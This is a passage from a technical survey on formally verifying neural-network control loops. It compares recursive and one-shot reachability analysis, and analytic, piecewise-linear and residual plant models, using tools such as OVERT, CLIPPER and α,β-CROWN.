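The initial set is the square [−1, 1]², with area 4. After one step it is a diamond, whose smallest bounding box is [−√2, √2]², with area 8. Rotating this box and boxing the result again gives [−2, 2]², with area 16. But two steps make a quarter turn, which maps the initial square onto itself, so the true set is again [−1, 1]². After eight steps, the recursive box has 256 times the area of the true set.

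This loop has no ReLUs, so the whole error comes from losing the correlation between the coordinates. After two steps the first coordinate is (x₁′ − x₂′)/√2. The box allows it to reach 2, when x₁′ = √2 and x₂′ = −√2. But x₁′ = √2 only if the loop starts at (1, −1), which makes x₂′ zero. The box loses this relation because it keeps only the range of each coordinate. One-shot analysis multiplies the two rotation matrices first, which reduces the coordinate to −x₂, with range [−1, 1].

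Looser relaxations add a separate error at the next ReLU. Suppose this coordinate, v, enters a ReLU after the second step. The upper line of the relaxation is 0.5v + 0.5 over the true range [−1, 1], but 0.5v + 1 over the recursive range [−2, 2]. At v = 0 the true output is zero, but the relaxed neuron can output up to 1 instead of up to 0.5, so the restart loosens the bound even for a state that the loop really visits. The restart can also make a neuron unstable. For example, a neuron with input v + 1.5 always has a positive input over the true range, but not over the recursive one.

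Short time steps make the boxes grow more because they require more restarts. For a rotation by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, each restart multiplies the width of a square box by cos θ + sin θ. A quarter turn in two 45-degree steps doubles the width, while nine 10-degree steps multiply it by 3.76. Contraction counteracts this growth. If the loop also shrinks the state by 30 per cent at each 45-degree step, the boxes shrink by about 1 per cent a step. With only 20 per cent contraction, they grow by 13 per cent a step, even though every trajectory converges to zero.

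A richer shape can avoid the loss. An octagon with faces in the right eight directions represents both the square and the diamond exactly, and so does a star set. The exact hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu also avoid the loss at a restart, but their complexity grows. The choice between one-shot and recursive analysis therefore matters most when the user has to simplify the set between steps.

### When unrolling is provably tighter

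Chen and colleagues prove that, for a class of verifiers they call separable, the one-shot set lies inside the recursive set. A separable verifier encloses each operation of the network with its own constraints, and the constraints of different operations share no auxiliary variables. MILP encodings, relaxed linear programs and CROWN's backward substitution are all separable. The theorem covers networks of any architecture, including a loop with separate networks for the plant, the sensor and the controller, and allows bounded disturbances.

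In the proof, the recursive analysis becomes one large optimization problem in which the steps before and after a cut may belong to different trajectories, as long as the later part starts inside the box. The one-shot analysis requires a single set of values for the whole horizon. Every one-shot solution therefore also solves the recursive problem, so the recursive bound cannot be tighter. In the rotation example, the false corner of the box combines the first coordinate of one trajectory with the second coordinate of another.

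Whether one-shot bounds are tighter than recursive ones depends on the verifier. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a ReLU network trained to approximate the Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. The one-shot bounds were tighter with backward substitution, but after only two steps they were looser with forward linear bound propagation, which starts at the first layer and computes linear bounds on each layer in terms of the initial state.

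The proof also assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each neuron, which may not be true in practice. In the running example, the relaxed MILP with interval bounds on the ReLU inputs gave a maximum of 1.16 for two unrolled steps. Restarting after the first step from the relaxed range [−0.5, 1.0] lowers this to 0.83, because the interval calculation for the second step then begins with a narrower range, which tightens the upper lines of its ReLUs. The unrolled program also gives 0.83, without cutting the network, if the narrower range is used to compute the later neurons' bounds.

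Chen and colleagues compared recursive and one-shot analysis on a cart that balances a pole. They trained a network with two layers of 100 ReLUs to predict the closed loop under a predictive controller, in steps of 0.05 seconds, and bounded it with relaxed linear programs. The recursive boxes became too large to be informative within eight steps, while one-shot analysis gave informative boxes for 30 steps. However, one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds of solver time for eight steps, compared with 3.1 seconds for recursive analysis.

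Their other cart-pole model has a separate controller network, like the loops considered here. Its plant is a linear model plus a small tanh network, and a bounded disturbance acts at every step. With backward linear bounds, one-shot analysis was again tighter and took about twice as long (2.22 seconds against 1.01), but after three steps both sets of bounds were too loose to be useful. Unrolling removes the error from restarts but leaves the error from a poor relaxation of the network itself.

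Disturbances also weaken one advantage of unrolling, which is that a longer horizon adds no new inputs to split. When a disturbance enters at every step, each unrolled copy adds its own input variables.

Chen and colleagues also tried shapes with more faces in the recursive analysis. On the oscillator, using eight faces instead of a box's four narrowed the gap between the two approaches, as the octagon does in the rotation example. But each extra face needs another optimization, and good directions for the faces are hard to choose when there are many state variables.

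### Unrolling with a learned camera

Cai and colleagues tested unrolling on the taxiing aircraft described earlier, in which the image generator is learned but the plant is not. The experiment is still relevant to a learned plant, because each control period passes through a large network and the user must decide how many periods to join.

At each restart, they replace the reachable set with all the grid cells that it touches. When they join m control periods, they do this once every m steps on the main path. They also compute the sets after 1 to m − 1 steps, so that the proof covers the times in between.

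They first tried to append the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer. α,β-CROWN could not bound the next state because the equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the initial bounds on that angle were loose enough to include values where the tangent is infinite. They instead used nnenum to compute exact star sets for the network, and a linear approximation of the equations with a bound on its error.

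| Method | Cells after two steps, from one cell | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline, controller and plant bounded separately | 55 | 661 | not given |
| Joined, restart every step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Joined, restart every two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The final set is the region near the center of the taxiway where the aircraft settles. The baseline's final set is 175 per cent larger than the one from two-step unrolling, a difference of 421 cells. Joining the network to the equations within a single step removes 278 of those cells, so only about a third of the reduction comes from unrolling. Adding the second step took about 77 times as much computation, but this ratio is rough because the totals combine machines with different hardware.

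In the original problem, all three methods proved that the aircraft converges towards the center. Cai and colleagues then made the problem harder by doubling the width and height of the cells, and only two-step unrolling could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. In another version, with a less thoroughly trained controller, the baseline failed, but joining the network and the equations for one step was enough.

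Their other system is a car that must brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. The equations are linear, so they could append them to the network and use α,β-CROWN. The grid has 10,000 cells, and the table gives the number that they proved safe with a convolutional controller. (An appendix appears to swap the labels for 5 and 20 Hz. The values below follow the main text.)

| Control frequency | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
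|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |

At 20 Hz, restarting every step could not prove safety even for a car nearly at rest 60 meters from the obstacle. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimeters in one control period, but each cell is 60 centimeters long. If the car might cross a cell boundary, the analysis adds the whole neighboring cell to the computed set. The next step starts from anywhere in that cell, so the set advances one cell at a time until it reaches the obstacle.

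Lowering the control frequency has a similar effect to unrolling because it reduces the number of restarts per second. At 5 Hz with three steps joined, 3.5 per cent of the cells remained undecided, compared with 38.7 per cent at 20 Hz. The controller became slightly worse, with 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells in simulation. With a learned plant, a user could also train the dynamics network to predict a longer time step, but the proof would then not cover the states between predictions.

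Unrolling added less to the computing time for the car than for the aircraft. At 10 Hz, the time rose from 125 GPU-hours for one step to 374 for three. The aircraft analysis used exact star sets, which can split at every unstable neuron, while the car analysis used linear bounds.

### The case for cutting

Bounds loosen with depth, but Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that restarting would not tighten them if the relaxations stayed the same. But in practice the user has a fixed amount of time, and bounding one step of the network takes less time than bounding ten. Recursive analysis can use the time it saves to analyze smaller boxes. Everett and colleagues, for example, restart at every step and divide the initial set to recover some of the lost precision. The theorem does not determine which approach gives tighter bounds in equal time.

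Limited GPU memory can rule out unrolling the whole horizon. Training a controller against its bounds requires the gradient of the bounds, and to compute that gradient the GPU has to store the computation for every unrolled step. Wu and colleagues found that this exceeded the memory of a typical GPU as the horizon grew, so they cut the horizon into segments at steps k₁, k₂ and so on. They compute a box that bounds the state at k₁, use it as the input for the steps from k₁ to k₂, and repeat this until the end of the horizon. Training computes the gradient only through the last segment, so memory use depends on the length of that segment instead of the whole horizon.

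The table gives their times for 20 training epochs on the lane-following task, using one region of the initial set.

| Horizon | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrolled network | 9.6 s | 38.1 s | 105.9 s | 185.5 s |
| Segments | 9.4 s | 9.4 s | 17.4 s | 24.8 s |

The planar quadrotor gave a similar result, with 19.6 seconds against 152.1 for 20 steps. These figures measure speed, not the width of the bounds. Wu and colleagues expect the box at each cut to be fairly tight, because the same controller acts at every step and training keeps tightening its bounds. A user verifying an existing controller cannot rely on that training, so the long horizons Wu and colleagues verified are weaker evidence for using segments there. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* goes further and restarts at every step during training.

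### Mixed schedules

A user can also combine short and long queries. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a fixed schedule that works backward from a target set. It computes several one-step sets, then one multi-step set to remove some of the accumulated error, and repeats. The schedule is hard to choose because the best length for the long queries depends on the loop.

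Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, choose the length automatically from a time budget. Their algorithm bounds one step, then two, then three, and so on, starting from the initial set each time. It stops lengthening the queries when it estimates that a longer one would leave too little time to finish the horizon, then covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly the longest length reached. This keeps the early sets tight, which matters because their errors compound over all the later steps.

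They tested it with a MILP-based method on a car whose controller has 100 ReLUs. They measured the error by dividing the total volume of the computed boxes by the total volume of boxes drawn around a million simulated trajectories.

| Schedule | Volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restart every step | 37.7 | 10.3 s |
| Chosen by hand | 4.90 | 400 s |
| Chosen automatically | 3.89 | 117 s |

A larger time budget usually gave tighter sets but does not guarantee them. A short query from a tight set can give a better bound than a long query from a loose one, so the positions of the cuts matter as well as their number. The algorithm can also exceed its budget, because it estimates query time as proportional to the number of steps, while the actual time grows exponentially in the worst case.

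Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, use the safety property to decide where to unroll. A loose box is acceptable if it is far from every obstacle, so their method, CARV, computes one-step boxes until one touches an unsafe region. It then recomputes that box with a single query from an earlier box that it has already tightened. If this is not enough, it rebuilds the sequence from the initial set in jumps of a chosen maximum length.

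They compared it with other approaches on a ground robot that has to pass two obstacles in 52 steps. The robot has three state variables and a controller with 70 ReLUs, and all the approaches used CROWN bounds.

| Approach | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restart every step from each of 648 initial cells | proved safe | 540 s |
| One-shot for every step | out of memory | – |
| Fixed mixed schedule | not proved | 9.7 s |
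| CARV | proved safe | 9.3 s |

The fixed schedule took about as long as CARV but used its long queries in the wrong places. The division into 648 cells also filled all 32 gigabytes of memory, and Rober and How had to find it by trial and error. CARV was not sensitive to the maximum jump length, provided it was large enough. But its sets are tight only near the obstacles the user specified, so a new obstacle may require another run.

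### Where to cut

In both comparisons the plant was a set of equations, so no dynamics network added to the depth. A learned plant adds its own layers at every step, so long queries take more computation, but the errors from restarting have the same causes as they do with equations. A sensible default is therefore to do as CARV does, restarting at every step and using a longer query only where the proof fails.

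One-shot analysis is better for a short horizon with a narrow safety margin, especially if the state variables are strongly coupled, as in the rotation example. It is also better for finding counterexamples, because a violation found after a restart may begin at a state the loop never reaches, as may a violation of a one-step certificate. Some recent work still favors analyzing the whole horizon at once. For example, the 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues preserves the correlations across all time steps.

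Restarting works better when the horizon is long and the loop contracts quickly enough to offset the growth of the boxes. It can also extend a proof to all future time. If the box at the end of a segment fits inside the box where that segment began, every later state stays within the boxes already computed. The taxiing analysis reached this point after 22 simulated seconds with restarts at every step, and after 26 with restarts at every second step.

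The rotating loop shows that the position of the cut can decide whether the boxes stay bounded. They grow forever with a restart at every step, but with a restart at every second step, the box returns exactly to [−1, 1]², and the box between restarts is [−√2, √2]². Unrolling two steps at a time therefore proves that the state never leaves [−√2, √2]², although neither box is invariant under a single step.

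## What a piecewise-linear plant gains over an analytic one

The plants for the taxiing aircraft, the braking car and the ground robot were all given by equations. A user with such equations does not need a dynamics network, but may still fit one so that ReLU is the only nonlinearity in the loop. Akintunde and colleagues did this with the pendulum's sine and cosine. The user can instead keep the equations, which makes the plant analytic, and have the verifier bound their nonlinear functions.

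A MILP or SMT solver can encode a ReLU plant without linearization error (the gap between a curve and the straight lines that replace it), so every counterexample is a trajectory of the model. Case splitting always terminates because each ReLU has only two cases. One tool can also verify the whole loop, without a second tool to handle sines.

Equations have no fitting error, and they often contain few nonlinear terms. The unicycle, a benchmark in which a car drives on a plane, has only two: v·cos θ and v·sin θ, where v is the speed and θ the heading. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) also objects to fitted plants because a proof that the fitted model has no counterexample does not show that the original equations have none. This objection is weaker for plants such as soft robots, where nobody has accurate equations to verify instead.

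### One term in three forms

The term v·sin θ is the rate at which the unicycle's second coordinate changes. Let v range over [1, 2] and θ over [0, 1] radians, so s = sin θ ranges over [0, 0.84].

Sidrane and colleagues' method, OVERT, first replaces the sine with piecewise-linear bounds. The sine is concave on this interval, so its chords lie below the curve and its tangents lie above it. A single chord from end to end is up to 0.060 below the curve. With two chords, OVERT makes them meet where the curve has the same slope as the single chord, because this minimizes the area between the chords and the curve. Here they meet at θ = 0.57, and the largest gap falls to 0.016. Each extra piece adds binary variables to the MILP.

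The product v·s takes more work, because OVERT bounds only functions of one variable. It uses the identity

v·s = exp(log v + log s)

after shifting and scaling both factors so that the logarithms never receive zero. The product becomes two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own upper and lower bounds. The whole term therefore needs bounds on four curves.

A verifier based on linear bounds can keep the product and enclose it between planes, which need no binary variables. Since s and v − 1 are never negative, (v − 1)s ≥ 0, so v·s ≥ s. Similarly, (2 − v)s ≥ 0 gives v·s ≤ 2s, and the upper limit on s gives two more planes. At the middle of the box, where v = 1.5 and s = 0.42, the true product is 0.63 and the planes allow any value from 0.42 to 0.84.

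A fitted ReLU network replaces the product with a slightly different function. One can build a small example by hand from the identity

v·s = ¼(v + s)² − ¼(v − s)²

by replacing each square with four straight segments of equal width. This takes three ReLUs per square, and the resulting network is within 0.013 of the true product everywhere. A MILP solver can encode it exactly, but before any splitting its bounds are no tighter than the planes. At the middle of the box, the six relaxed ReLUs also allow any output from 0.42 to 0.84.

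The two forms differ once the verifier starts to split. For the analytic form, cutting the ranges of v and s into four parts each gives 16 boxes, and each box needs a new set of planes. The network has at most 16 linear pieces, and its bounds are exact on each piece.

| Form of v·s | Width of the bounds, unsplit | Width after 16 cases | Error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product between planes | 0.42 | 0.026 | none |
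| Network with six ReLUs | 0.42 | 0 | up to 0.013 either way |

After 16 cases, both forms leave about the same uncertainty about the true product. The proof accounts for this uncertainty when it uses the equations, because their bounds include it, but not when it uses the network, where the error is in the model itself. Splitting further into 64 boxes narrows the gap between the planes to 0.007 but doesn't reduce the network's error, which would require fitting a larger network.

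Small fitting errors can add up over a long horizon. Also replacing the sine with its two chords raises the network's error to as much as 0.046. The unicycle benchmark has 50 steps of 0.2 seconds, so an error of that size could shift the predicted position by 0.46 if it always had the same sign and the controller did not correct it. The goal region extends only 0.2 to either side of its center in that direction.

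The equations have their greatest advantage on small sets. In the benchmark, the initial speed and heading each vary by only 0.01. Over that box, the planes and a pair of lines around the sine leave less than 0.0001 of uncertainty in the term. Dai and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ for their largest dynamics network, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. As the reachable set grows, the planes become looser and this advantage shrinks.

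### Functions without finite bounds

Some equations can leave a verifier with no bound, as the tangent did on the taxiing aircraft. The tangent of 1.5 radians is 14, the tangent of 1.57 is 1,256, and at π/2, just above 1.57, the function has no finite value. As Cai and colleagues point out, α,β-CROWN supports the tangent, so a list of supported operations is not enough to predict whether a proof attempt will start. Division causes the same problem if the denominator's range includes zero.

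A ReLU network's output is finite on every bounded box, so the verifier can always compute a bound and tighten it by splitting the box. If the box extends beyond the training data, however, the network may predict the plant's behavior poorly there, so a bound that is correct for the network may not hold for the plant.

Cai and colleagues instead used exact star sets, which avoid infinite bounds. The method requires a controller of moderate size with only ReLU activations, so it could not be used for the braking car.

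### Piecewise-linear bounds with a guarantee

A user can also give a MILP solver a piecewise-linear plant without fitting anything. OVERT's upper and lower bounds enclose the equations, so a proof about the bounds also holds for the equations. However, a counterexample may be spurious, because the bounds also allow values that the equations never produce.

Sidrane and colleagues also protect the proof against rounding errors. They move every bound slightly outward and take the ends of each reachable range from the solver's dual solution, which cannot underestimate the range. In their experiments, they added segments until the bounds were within 2 per cent of the true functions.

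OVERT was compared with dReal, which reasons about sines directly, on a pendulum over 25 steps and a cart stabilized by a rotating weight over 15 steps. The controllers had 50 and 75 ReLUs.

| Problem | dReal, original equations | OVERT, piecewise-linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no answer in 12 hours | 77 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 3.5 hours | 79 s |

Both tools analyzed the same systems, so this is some evidence that piecewise-linear plants are easier to verify. But dReal is a general-purpose solver with no special method for ReLUs, and much of its difficulty may have come from the controller.

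In the same experiments, solving time depended much more on the controller's binary variables than on those in the plant's bounds, so adding segments to the plant made little difference. This weakens the case for a fitted dynamics network, which would add ReLUs of the same kind as the controller's. If those ReLUs are what slow the solver, replacing a few sines with a network could make the problem harder.

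*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertPoly, which extends OVERT's bounds to functions of several variables. OvertPoly places a grid over the inputs, assigns a lower and an upper value to each grid point, and connects neighboring points with flat pieces. For v·sin θ, this gives one faceted surface below the true surface and another above it, and the space between them is a polyhedral enclosure.

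Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use the same enclosures to work backward from goal and unsafe states. They note that a MILP can describe an enclosure exactly. The solver therefore adds no looseness beyond the gap between the enclosure's two surfaces, and a finer grid narrows that gap.

### Splitting a curve

In 2018, anyone who wanted to verify the controller and plant together with a network verifier had little choice but to make the plant piecewise linear. Verifiers now accept sines and products in the same graph as the controller. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) also extended neuron splitting to such operations in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN.

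Choosing where to split is harder for a sine than for a ReLU, which has one sensible split point, at zero, because it is linear on both sides. The midpoint of a sine's range can be a poor choice, so GenBaB searches for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes good points for many possible ranges in advance and looks them up in a table during the proof. If one value feeds several curves, as θ feeds both the sine and the cosine in the unicycle, GenBaB uses the sum of their areas to choose the point.

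The gain was largest for strongly curved functions. By splitting sines, GenBaB raised the share of properties verified from 4 to 60 per cent on a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons. These properties concerned a classifier's robustness, so the figures do not measure the effect of splitting on a plant.

Splitting never makes the bounds on a curve exact. Each halving of the sine's range in the example cuts the largest gap to roughly a quarter of its previous size. If a property holds with some margin, the gaps eventually become smaller than that margin and the proof succeeds. A ReLU plant has finitely many cases, so splitting always gives an answer, even without a margin. For a property with a comfortable margin, the choice between the two forms depends on how many splits each needs, and in the product example both needed about the same number.

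### Equations and controller in one graph

CLIPPER, the 2026 verifier from Akinwande and colleagues, puts OvertPoly's enclosures into the graph as nodes, next to the controller's ReLUs. To get a lower plane for an enclosure, CLIPPER chooses the plane's slopes, then lowers the plane until it is at or below the enclosure's lower value at every grid point. The enclosure's surfaces are linear between grid points, so the plane stays at or below the lower surface there too. Any slopes give a sound bound, so CLIPPER can optimize them as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

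If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a ReLU or cut the range of a state variable at any time step. It chooses the option that it estimates will improve the bound most. A cut in the middle of the horizon tightens every enclosure that uses that variable at that step. On two benchmarks, with 96 boxes each, such cuts made the final reachable sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than cuts to the initial set alone, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

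Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 2025 problems of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems. The suite has 12 problems on nine systems with neural controllers. All nine plants are equations, so the suite does not directly test a network plant. The competition poses the problems in continuous time, and the team converted them to discrete steps.

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA solved eight, and the MILP tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify (the verifier built on OVERT) solved four each. Four of the ten problems CLIPPER solved have false properties, and for those "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. The table gives the times in seconds for the four problems that both MILP tools support.

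| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum (property is false) | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On the unicycle, CLIPPER was about 50 times faster than OvertPoly and 200 times faster than OVERTVerify. All three tools use piecewise-linear bounds on the equations, so the speedup comes from how they process those bounds. The paper that introduced OvertPoly reports that OvertPoly performs better than CORA, but CORA was faster on three of the four problems in these later runs. The timings are the developers' own, and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote the papers on CLIPPER, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify.

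CORA also beat CLIPPER on the unicycle by a factor of six. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably because the unicycle's reachable set rotates as the car turns. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the set, while CLIPPER encloses it in a box at every step. For this problem, the shape of the enclosing sets may matter more than whether the plant is piecewise-linear or analytic.

A ReLU plant would not have helped with most of the problems that the MILP tools could not attempt, because the controllers in those problems have smooth activations, which the tools cannot encode. It would not have helped much with CLIPPER's two failures either. One is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller. The other is a spacecraft docking problem whose plant is already linear, so it has no linearization error to remove.

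### How much the relaxation of the plant matters

Akinwande and colleagues compared three ways of bounding the unicycle's two nonlinear terms. The first encloses each whole term, such as v·sin θ, between two planes. The other two bound the sine or cosine and the product separately, using either OVERT's or CROWN's bounds, and then combine the results. For each method, they measured the volume of the reachable set at step 15, without splitting.

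| Bounds on the plant | Volume, relative to CROWN's | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of planes for the whole term | 3.4 | 12.4 s |
| Separate bounds from OVERT | 1.02 | 88.3 s |
| Separate bounds from CROWN | 1 | 88.0 s |

The set has four dimensions, so a volume 3.4 times as large means each side is about 35 per cent longer on average. CLIPPER uses the looser planes because they take a seventh of the time, and it uses the time saved for splitting. OVERT's and CROWN's bounds gave almost the same volume. OVERT's extra segments help a MILP solver, which can choose between them, but have little effect when a single pair of planes has to cover them all.

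Over the whole suite, CLIPPER never chose to split a ReLU, because it always estimated a larger improvement from cutting the plant's enclosures. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 ReLUs were unstable in the first pass, and most of the looseness came from the plant. Sidrane and colleagues found that the controller mattered more, but they measured the time to solve a MILP whose many segments already followed the plant's curves closely. CLIPPER starts with one pair of planes for each term, so the plant's curvature is its main source of error.

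Replacing a plant with a ReLU network may not tighten the relaxation, even when the plant causes most of the looseness. In the six-ReLU example, the network's relaxation was as loose as that of the product it replaced. A network could still help if most of its neurons were stable over the sets in question, because it would then be nearly linear there. But the true function is usually close to linear on such small sets too, so the planes that bound it are also tight.

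Equations also allow arguments that need no network verifier. Akinwande and colleagues revisited the braking car, where Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided at 20 Hz. Under the equations, the car loses a little speed at every step even if the controller never brakes. A cell is therefore safe if this loss alone would stop the car in time, which takes microseconds to check. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of the cells by combining this argument with CLIPPER's bounds. With a learned plant, the user would first have to prove that the network always predicts such a loss of speed.

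### Networks with a proved error

Verifying a fitted network can be as sound as verifying the equations if the network's error has a proven bound. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a ReLU network to approximate a plant's equations and prove that the error stays below a chosen bound throughout a region. They then add a disturbance to the network's output that can take any value up to that bound. Within the region, some value of the disturbance makes the output match the equations, so a safety proof for the network with its disturbance also covers the equations.

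In the product example, adding a disturbance w with |w| ≤ 0.013 to the output of the six-ReLU network turns it into such an abstraction. In the running example, the next state stays below 0.6 with a margin of 0.1, so if the dynamics network approximated a set of equations with a proven error of less than 0.1, the one-step limit would also hold for the equations.

Proving the error limit still requires reasoning about the original curves, but only once and for the plant alone. The closed-loop analysis afterwards involves only ReLUs and the disturbance. A tighter error limit reduces the effect of the disturbance but may need a larger network. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) examines this trade-off for three kinds of activation function, because the activation determines the type of model the verifier receives.

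Abate and colleagues work in continuous time, where a ReLU network gives a hybrid automaton with one linear mode for each activation pattern. They verified these automata with SpaceEx, a tool for linear hybrid systems, and got results comparable to those of Flow\*, a mature tool that analyzes the equations directly. The abstraction also worked on models whose slope grows without bound near some points, as the slope of √x does near zero. They say existing tools cannot handle such models.

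These results show that a ReLU abstraction can work about as well as the original equations, and can be the better choice when those equations are badly behaved. The verifier changed along with the plant's form, so the results do not isolate the effect of the form. The method also needs equations to prove a bound on the abstraction's error. A network trained on measurements has no such equations, so its user has to assume an error bound or estimate one from data.

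### Indirect evidence

None of the studies discussed here verifies a system in both piecewise-linear and analytic form with the same controller and tool, so the evidence on which is easier to verify is indirect. OVERT and dReal analyzed the same systems but with different solvers, as did SpaceEx and Flow\*. VNN-COMP modeled the planar quadrotor with equations in 2024 and with a ReLU network in 2025, but in separate benchmarks. A fair test would add the network's proven error bound to the ReLU version as a disturbance, because otherwise its property would be easier to prove.

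The case for keeping the equations has grown stronger since 2018, when the tools for ReLU networks could handle little else. A user who has equations, a verifier that can bound them, and a property with some margin has little to gain from fitting a network. A ReLU plant is still the natural choice if the data came first, or if the user needs a definite answer from an exact solver. It can also help when the equations contain a term, such as a tangent, that the verifier cannot bound over the required range. The user can then replace only that term with a ReLU approximation that has a proved error limit.

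## Physics equations with a neural residual term

Instead of replacing an awkward term, a user can keep all the equations and train a network on what they leave out, such as friction or air resistance. The plant model is then

next state = P(x, u) + r(x, u)

where P is the physics and r is the residual term, a network trained on the difference between the physics and the measurements.

*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) presents an early model of this kind for a drone. Close to the ground, the air from the rotors changes the lift in ways that standard formulas describe poorly, so the researchers kept the equations of motion and added a network to predict the missing aerodynamic force. A pilot flew the drone for about six minutes to collect training data. The researchers then calculated the force that the network had to predict by subtracting gravity and the predicted thrust from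 the drone's mass times its measured acceleration.

*Universal differential equations* generalize this idea by using networks for unknown terms of a differential equation. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* gives the example of a predator–prey model that keeps the known equation for each species and uses a network for the interactions between species.

### What the physics contributes

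A model that adds a neural residual to physics equations keeps the known relationships exact. For example, a drone's position changes at a rate equal to its velocity, but a network that predicts the whole state has to learn this from data and will get it slightly wrong. In a planar quadrotor, three of the six state variables (two positions and the tilt angle) are the integrals of the other three, so the residual needs at most three outputs.

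A residual network sometimes needs far fewer outputs than the physics model has equations. *Scientific Machine Learning-assisted Model Discovery from Telemetry Data* (2026) describes a physics model with 36 states and a network that at first corrected all 28 of the model's differential equations. Most of the corrections were close to zero, and a new network with only two outputs predicted equally well. But the new network still took all 36 states as inputs, and fewer outputs do not always mean fewer hidden neurons. The drone's network had four hidden layers for three outputs, and when Shi and colleagues replaced it with a linear formula, the drone could not complete its landing.

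A residual can also tighten the bounds. Suppose x is a vehicle's velocity, in [−1, 1], the action u changes it directly, and drag removes a fifth of it at each step:

P(x, u) = x + u

r(x) = −0.2 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(−x)

The controller is u = −0.5x, which needs no ReLUs. The next state is 0.5x − 0.2x = 0.3x, so its exact range is [−0.3, 0.3]. The relaxed MILP gives this range without splitting.

A network that predicted the whole effect of x would have to represent 0.8x, for example as 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.8 ReLU(−x). The plant and the number of ReLUs are the same, but the relaxed range grows to [−0.4, 0.4]. At x = 0, the relaxed ReLU(x) can output 0.5 instead of zero, which a weight of 0.8 turns into an error of 0.4 in the next state. With the residual's weight of 0.2, the error is only 0.1, which is too small to affect the maximum.

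### Analyzing the sum as a whole

If the physics is linear or piecewise linear and r is a ReLU network, their sum has an exact MILP encoding. When the physics is linear, all the binary variables come from the controller and the residual. Dai and colleagues note that their method extends easily to piecewise-linear plants, such as soft robots and systems with contact. They modeled their own plants entirely with neural networks, and the solver's limits kept the one for the three-dimensional quadrotor small and inaccurate. A network of the same size might have been more accurate as a correction to linear physics, but they did not test this.

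An exact MILP cannot encode the sines and products in P, but a verifier based on linear bounds can relax them and the ReLUs in r in one graph. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) also handles equations and networks in one framework. Adding P and r is a linear operation, so it needs no relaxation, and the backward pass preserves the cancellation between 0.5x and −0.2x in the example.

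### Replacing the residual with a bound

The user can also run a verifier on r alone to find its range over all relevant states and actions, then replace the network with a disturbance w that can take any value in that range. The closed-loop analysis then contains no plant network. In the example, r lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so the next state is 0.5x + w, with range [−0.7, 0.7]. This range is much wider than the exact one because drag always opposes the motion, while the disturbance can also push the vehicle forward.

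A compromise is to keep linear bounds on r instead of only its range. Li and colleagues show how to make α,β-CROWN return such bounds. If the verifier chooses them to make the range of r as narrow as possible, they are

−0.1x − 0.1 ≤ r(x) ≤ −0.1x + 0.1

and the next state lies within 0.1 of 0.4x, which gives [−0.5, 0.5]. The lines −0.3x − 0.1 and −0.3x + 0.1 are also valid bounds on r and would give the exact range of the loop. But a verifier that considers r alone would not choose them, because they allow r to reach 0.4.

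Another option is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that r changes by at most L times the change in its input. A ReLU never amplifies a change, so multiplying together each weight matrix's largest singular value gives a valid L. In the example, these values are √2 and 0.2√2, so L = 0.4. Since r(0) = 0, the residual is at most 0.4|x| in magnitude, and the next state is at most 0.9|x| in magnitude.

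The true constant is 0.2, so this estimate is twice as large as necessary. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. The paper also lists methods that estimate the constant, including one based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization.

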